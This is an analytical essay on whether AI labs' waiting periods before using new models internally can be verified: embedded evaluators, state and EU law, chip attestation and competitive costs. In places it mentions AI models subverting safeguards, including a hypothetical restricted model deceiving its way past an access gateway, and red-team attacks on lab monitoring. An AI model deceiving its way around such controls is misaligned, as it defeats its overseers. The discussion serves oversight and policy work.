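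Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's access had started. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

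These terms are better than the ones the labs first wanted. Reuters had reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers the company is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, again subject to redactions.

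Neither Anthropic nor METR appears to have said that the team will check the 14-day wait, though the September pledge is broad enough to cover it. METR's access to internal systems might let it examine the gateway logs and interview the people who used the model. Training code would be harder to check. A breach there would involve new code written by the restricted model, but code that defines a model's architecture is presumably off limits to METR. Anthropic could instead show METR which model wrote each change, without showing the code itself.

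### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study the safety of AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments concern models during training and internal use, so they at least cover the stages that matter for limits on using AI to develop AI.

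Apollo's review of OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use. The team will see selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask the team to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

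The terms for interviews are stricter. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that her team had used a restricted model on day 6. Apollo could report this only if OpenAI attested to it or Apollo could confirm it from records, so a breach that left no record might never become public.

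Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will select the staff Apollo can speak to, and in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about the article's wording, but the article takes these terms from the announcements.

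OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted experimenters to ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

### Does the access match the promise?

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and notes that the company admitted them voluntarily. But he concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a weaker promise from late September, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz thinks this may be a retreat from the pledge and hopes he is wrong.

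thezvi extends the complaint to the labs in general in his response to Amodei's second essay. He writes that even a company with no misconduct has intellectual property to hide, which makes full access expensive and annoying.

The companies give much the same reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety, such as compute and training information, could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see this information and publish reasoned conclusions. The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

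Outsiders need compute and training information to check a waiting period. If Anthropic redacted it, as it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's acceleration, the public could read METR's verdict but not test it. A lab could publish the start and end dates of each wait, the number of exceptions and the evaluator's conclusion without revealing much. Competitors would learn when a model finished training, which is a real drawback, but for a 14-day wait the lab could publish the dates a few months late.

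Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. That would suit a waiting period well, because evaluators could disprove a claim such as "No capability team used this model before 15 March" by finding one earlier session by such a team, while a claim to have paced development responsibly is too vague to disprove.

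### Who pays, and who can say no

METR takes no payment from the labs and relies on donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations and on money from public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August, METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. It still depends on the labs for access.

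Other evaluators have closer business ties to the labs. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. But Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, have each agreed to commit at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. At OpenAI, Goodfire will use its own platform to both debug and assess training runs, so it will partly be judging work it has helped with.

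Outside evaluators can also face pressure from sources other than money. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and close social ties to the people it examines, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges the ties, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

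METR's record is some evidence that it isn't soft on the labs. After reviewing Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was very low, METR wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives its reasons. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026 and found new vulnerabilities, as METR and Redwood Research later did at OpenAI.

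The objections about staffing and authority are harder to answer. Mother Jones reports that three researchers had six days on site over three visits for the Hugging Face investigation, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Six people should be able to check one waiting period, because the sample of sessions takes about a week to read, but they could not also assess every other risk at the company in the same two weeks.

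Outside evaluators such as METR have less authority than the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their findings. METR's only sanction would be to tell the public. That sanction has some force while Anthropic wants credit for openness, but only a law could require a lab to keep admitting evaluators it no longer wanted.

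### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier AI require labs to assess and manage the risks of using models internally and to disclose some of the results, but they don't limit AI-assisted AI development.

| Measure | What it requires on internal use |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use; a summary of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months; reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
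| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Nearly the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration with the state |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks over a model's whole life; reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | A voluntary pledge of internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators |

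California's SB 53 could make a waiting period binding if the lab wrote it into its published framework. The law covers developers that have begun a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations, and its stricter duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Kodama and Chen put the penalty for breaking the framework at up to $1 million per violation. For a company subject to the stricter duties, one fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

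Whether the promise is enforceable may therefore depend on which document contains it. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A wait promised only in the scaling policy might not be enforceable, even though it would look just as official.

SB 53 also requires a lab to report a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls. If a restricted model used deception to get past the gateway on the first day of a 14-day wait, New York's reporting deadline would fall on day 3, but California's 15-day deadline would fall after the wait had ended. Neither state would require a report if an engineer deliberately used the model to write a training kernel.

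**The European Union.** The Code of Practice comes closest to a limit. A company that signs it agrees to develop or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, but the company defines the criteria itself. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators and recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days with a model before release, about twice as long as Anthropic's wait.

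Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable. Anthropic and OpenAI cite it in their announcements about evaluators, so it may already have had some effect.

### Three gaps in the law

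Kwon and Casper examined the California, New York and EU rules as they stood in January 2026, along with a proposed federal law, and found three gaps that could leave internal systems without oversight.

Current laws leave unclear which internal uses of AI they cover. California and New York require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A lab could use a new model to work on its training code for two weeks and call this testing. The EU AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify for the exemption, but its limits are untested.

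The second gap is timing, because labs can change internal systems every day, while the states receive summaries every quarter and the company decides which changes are big enough to disclose sooner. Six 14-day waits could run back to back between two summaries. Under the EU rules, a material change in the model triggers a new assessment, which suits fast development better, but the company also decides which changes are material.

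Finally, regulators can't see which internal models exist, and they receive the company's summary instead of the underlying data. In the EU, a company doesn't have to submit the detailed report on a model until it places that model on the market. The federal proposal would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper compare this limited access with that at nuclear power stations, where American regulators keep their own inspectors on site.

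Later developments have narrowed the information gap most. Under New York's registration rule, the state will learn which companies to watch, but not which models they run. Enforcement of the EU rules began in August, which puts some pressure on companies to provide documents when asked. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI see far more than any of these regulators, but the labs invited them, and a lab that wanted to hide something could choose not to. The other two gaps look much as they did in January, because the Accord neither defines "extensive" use nor sets a shorter interval for reports.

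Amodei's proposed legislation would make embedded evaluators mandatory and add independent audits. thezvi supports both, but doubts that a law could specify risk reports well enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming them.

### What the chips can show

An inspector can estimate how much computing took place in a data centre by counting its chips and measuring its power use, then compare the estimate with the lab's records. Electricity meter readings are harder for a lab to falsify than its own records.

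Even a small gap in a lab's accounts of its chip use could hide a large training run. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and can account for 95% of their chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100 in training, the missing 5% would amount to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 14 days. That is more than twice the largest training run that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow.

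Better hardware records could show what the chips were computing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The lab would keep a record of each training run detailed enough to repeat it. Inspectors would pick some chips, read their fingerprints, and rerun parts of the training to check that the fingerprints match. If 1% of the chips had worked on a hidden run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. No frontier lab is known to use the scheme, which would require changes to the chips or their software and a reliable record of who owns the chips.

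Sampling is much less likely to detect small jobs. A ten-minute kernel test on eight of the 100,000 chips would have about a 2% chance of appearing in the same sample, even if inspectors took the sample while the test was running.

Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, may be the most useful technology for checking a waiting period. Some recent chips can already do this. If the statement also identified the model, an inspector could confirm that the capability cluster had never loaded the restricted model. That would nearly be enough to prove compliance with an age rule or a wait without exemptions, as long as the inspector knew about every cluster.

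Attestation can't show whether work claimed as exempt was really exempt. Suppose the restricted model writes 10,000 coding problems on a safety team's chips. The team could use the problems to test whether models cheat, or pass them to the pretraining team as training data. The chips perform the same operations in both cases, and the difference arises only afterward, when someone moves the file. Reinforcement learning makes checking harder still, because much of it consists of a model writing answers, which looks to an inspector much like serving customers.

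So a person who understands the research still has to read the work and determine what it was for. The hardware evidence reduces how much they have to read. If it shows that the restricted model ran only on the safety team's cluster, an evaluator can spend all 31 hours on the sessions from that cluster.

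## Would the rule hold under competition, and at what cost?

A lab can drop a voluntary rule when following it starts to hurt the lab, even if it lets outsiders check its compliance. Anthropic can end its 14-day wait at any time, and it will be most tempted to do so when a rival is about to overtake it. Labs' record of keeping or breaking earlier promises is the best guide to what it would do then.

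### What happened to earlier pledges

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the protections each required. GovAI notes that Anthropic committed to pausing development if the protections weren't ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's safety procedures.

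Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, saying that a pause by one lab would achieve little while its competitors carried on. It had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might weaken key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but many people had still understood the pledge as binding. Zvi concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

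But the policy did influence other companies. Zvi credits it with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks, an idea that California and New York later put into law. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. Even if other companies adopt a practice, the company that first promised it may not keep to it.

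Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The case for the clause is that one company's strict safeguards do less good when people can get the same capability elsewhere without them. Critics say the clause could let the least careful company lower everyone's standards. If two labs have such a clause, each can use the other's last adjustment to justify its next one.

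Labs have also kept promises. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had promised to build an internal method that could find ways past its filters on biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal didn't require it to slow its capability research.

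Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos from February to June is better evidence, because it required a sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. But that decision covered only one model, and a waiting period requires the same restraint every time.

Anthropic's 14-day wait does not depend on what rivals do, unlike its June pledge to slow down if others verifiably did the same. Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework would be more convincing if Anthropic also said what would lead it to shorten or abandon the 14-day wait.

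### How much of a lead the wait costs

Mathur reports that Amodei says leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If "a few months" means 90 days and all research stopped during a wait, a leading lab would lose about a sixth of its lead in one 14-day wait and all of it in one 90-day wait.

Research doesn't stop, because the lab can keep using its older models. But it has to wait again for each new model, and the small delays add up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the total delay using AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The last column below gives his median estimates of how much later AI would be able to automate nearly all white-collar work. He gives a range of delays for waits of 60 to 90 days, and the table assumes that the shortest delay corresponds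 to 60 days and the longest to 90.

| Wait | Cost of one wait if research stops | Cost of one wait if the older model is 80% as fast | Total delay over many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days | 2.8 days | About 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 60 days | 12 days | About 3.5 months |
| 90 days | 90 days | 18 days | About 5 months |

If these totals also apply to a lab that waits alone, a lab with a 90-day lead would keep about two-thirds of it under a 14-day wait but fall behind under a 60-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) reach a similar result for superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They find that a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

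Both estimates come from AI Futures' model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, and Lifland stresses that his figures are highly uncertain. A lab that waits could reduce its loss by learning from rivals that don't. Still, the estimates support Amodei's decision to adopt a short wait alone and ask Congress to impose a longer one on everyone. If all the American labs wait equally long, their ranking should change little.

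The remaining worry is that a delay would let Chinese labs catch up. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and adds two months because American labs often keep their best models in-house for a while. A four-month delay would use up nearly half of that nine-month lead if Chinese labs kept up their present pace.

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs might not be able to close the gap, because they gain a lot from following the leaders. They train on answers from American models, adopt methods that others have already proven, and buy training datasets months later at a fraction of the price. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs' 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks that training on American models'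 answers lets Chinese labs recover about half of that. A slowdown would give Chinese labs less to copy, so the gap would shrink by less than the full delay. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

This argument depends on scarce evidence about how much Chinese labs copy, and it becomes weaker if they can no longer copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but China's progress would also depend less on America's, so an American delay would shorten the lead by nearly the full length of the delay.

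### Lost research and lost sales

During a waiting period, a lab can sell a model that its own capability researchers are not yet allowed to use. The wait therefore slows the lab's research first and reduces its revenue only later, when the next model arrives late.

Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day. If the lab held it back from customers for 60 days, it would lose about $1.6 billion in sales. If the lab sold the model immediately but kept it out of research for 60 days, and research with the older model went 80% as fast, the successor would be 12 days late. If the successor would also bring in an extra $10 billion a year, that delay would cost about $330 million. Both estimates are too high if customers just buy later, and too low if they switch to a rival and stay there.

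Anthropic has also accepted the first kind of cost. It has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Tech Trenches describes this as a hold on some newer models until the filters against misuse improve, and notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Any sales lost to the hold are not a cost of the 14-day wait.

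Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus it filed in October that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Its shares still rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the wait and the delay to the next model. The rise is poor evidence that the measures cost Anthropic little, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

In Lifland's model, delaying the next pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A 14-day wait for every new model, which is the less publicised measure, would set them back by several times as much.

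If a developer starts selling a restricted model on the first day of the wait, a rival can buy access and use the model to write training code while the developer's own researchers are still waiting. Anthropic's promise binds only Anthropic. The law Amodei wants would bar everyone from using the model to improve future frontier models during the wait, but an American law would be hard to enforce against a lab in China. A developer could forbid such work in its terms of service, but it would struggle to tell a rival's training code from any other customer's software.

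### Keeping the letter of the rule

A lab under pressure can follow the rule exactly while arranging its work so that the wait has little effect. It may therefore not need to break or abandon the rule.

| What the lab does | What could reveal it | How well the control works |
|---|---|---|
| Relabels capability work as safety research | Outside experts read the work and trace where the results go | Partly, because some research is both |
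| Prepares training data before the wait | Labels and dates on every dataset | Well, if the rule covers a restricted model's earlier outputs |
| Moves work to contractors | Gateway logs, contracts, invoices and records of where data came from | Well inside the lab's systems, badly outside them |
| Relies on an older model that is nearly as good | Nothing, because the rule allows it | No good answer within a short wait |

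An auditor can look for relabelling by comparing how teams describe their work before, during and after a wait. If the number of "safety" sessions triples on day 1 and drops on day 15, that is a reason to look closer. But an honest safety team might produce the same pattern, because it has good reason to study a new model intensively at the start, so the auditor also has to check how the results were used. If half the results from those two weeks end up in the next training run, the label was probably wrong, or the exemption is too broad.

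This catches only crude relabelling. A lab can sincerely choose safety projects that also help its next model, and nobody will be able to tell from the logs that it would have chosen differently without the wait.

Dates and labels can show that a restricted model wrote a dataset before its wait began, but they won't prevent a lab from using an older model to prepare a thousand experiments during the wait and launching them all on day 15. That is ordinary planning, and a rule against it would be almost impossible to enforce. The lab could restore access gradually over a week or two, which would spread out the launches but lengthen the wait.

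**Contractors.** A contractor who works through the lab's own gateway leaves the same records as an employee. An independent supplier might buy public access to the new model, have it write a million coding problems, and sell them to the lab. The lab could claim that its own researchers never used the model. Its contracts should require suppliers to state which model wrote each batch and to give auditors access to their records. The lab should hold back batches from the restricted model until the wait ends. But a dishonest supplier can lie about where the text came from, and the lie may not be detectable from the text.

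Gould and Bostock say a waiting period has a modest effect because labs can still use the older model, which is only slightly behind the new one. Better monitoring would not help, because labs don't have to deceive an auditor to use the older model.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is fair if the aim is to keep the newest and least understood model out of its successor's training for a while, but it overstates how well the wait would keep research at a safe speed. For that, a lab would need a much longer wait, an age rule for every research model, or a limit on the compute for capability research. Lifland also favours a wait longer than 90 days.

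### What the different camps want

Amodei wants companies to start voluntarily and governments to follow with laws. He writes that nobody should rely on big technology companies' self-regulation alone. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That would be a large change of mind, and thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out in time that Anthropic couldn't do it safely.

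Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in Congress. He says the company has so far backed only one federal bill, and that the bill contained none of these proposals. According to Tech Trenches, the bill's draft, which became public in October, would have let the government stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules.

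Bullock says he will again regard Anthropic as "a basically good actor" if it devotes significant resources to a strong federal bill based on Amodei's principles, according to Common Dreams. He suggests that others write such a bill and ask the company to support or oppose it publicly. That test may come soon, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and could pass a bill, though the White House may not welcome it (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

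Representative Casar and Senator Sanders think slowing down is not enough. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations exist. Casar justifies the ban by saying that people could not control superintelligent systems. Strong evidence that people could control them would undermine his case, but it is hard to see how anyone would get that evidence without building something close to what the bill forbids.

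AI Futures wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland doubts Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small", because he thinks this would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but as slowly as the US could manage without losing. His main objection to building the most dangerous systems would also no longer apply if there were high confidence that people knew how to build them safely.

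Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI likewise considers Amodei's waiting periods too short. He argues that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. If the waiting periods were in force for a year and METR measured no further acceleration, that would be evidence against his view, though a chip shortage could produce the same result.

**Immediate limits.** The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants countries to pressure companies now. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, calls for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done". He takes up a demand by the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk. Unlike a 14-day wait, this limit would have no fixed end date. It would end only when the research was complete, but Brakel doesn't specify which results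 would be enough or who would judge them. He also wants governments to invest in technology to verify what chips are doing, so that the US and China could check each other's compliance.

The Institute for Progress would put preparation before any limit. This order is attractive because a government that lacks skilled inspectors or a reliable measure of AI-driven acceleration could easily impose a rule that is both costly and ineffective. But preparation can go on indefinitely. If the pace of AI research doubled again before agencies had hired the people to measure it, that would be a strong reason to adopt a rough limit first and improve it later.

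David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Tech Trenches expands on this argument, saying that Anthropic can afford government tests, embedded evaluators and a long wait after its recent $81 billion share offering, while a company trying to catch up would bear the same costs with far less money.

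The charge of regulatory capture has some force against mandatory testing, which has large fixed costs. It is weaker against a waiting period, which costs little to administer and would apply only to frontier companies with a much more capable new model. A company further behind could keep using its own best model during the wait. A final law that slowed the leaders and exempted the companies chasing them would be good evidence against the charge, while a law that did the reverse would support it.

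Some critics on the other side also fear capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of AI Futures argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a particular model will be, so regulators who approve models one at a time could give dangerous work official approval. A dependable way to predict a model's dangers would answer this objection. The objection applies much more to Amodei's proposals for testing and capability thresholds than to a fixed wait, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model is safe.

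People who think a wait would only delay useful technology can point out that nobody has proved it prevents harm. Labs could help settle this by recording what their safety teams find during each wait, and whether the findings change how they use the model afterwards. The delay would be easier to justify if the teams found serious faults during several waits that would otherwise have passed into the next model. If they found nothing in two years that ordinary testing would have missed, the critics would have a good case for dropping or replacing the rule.
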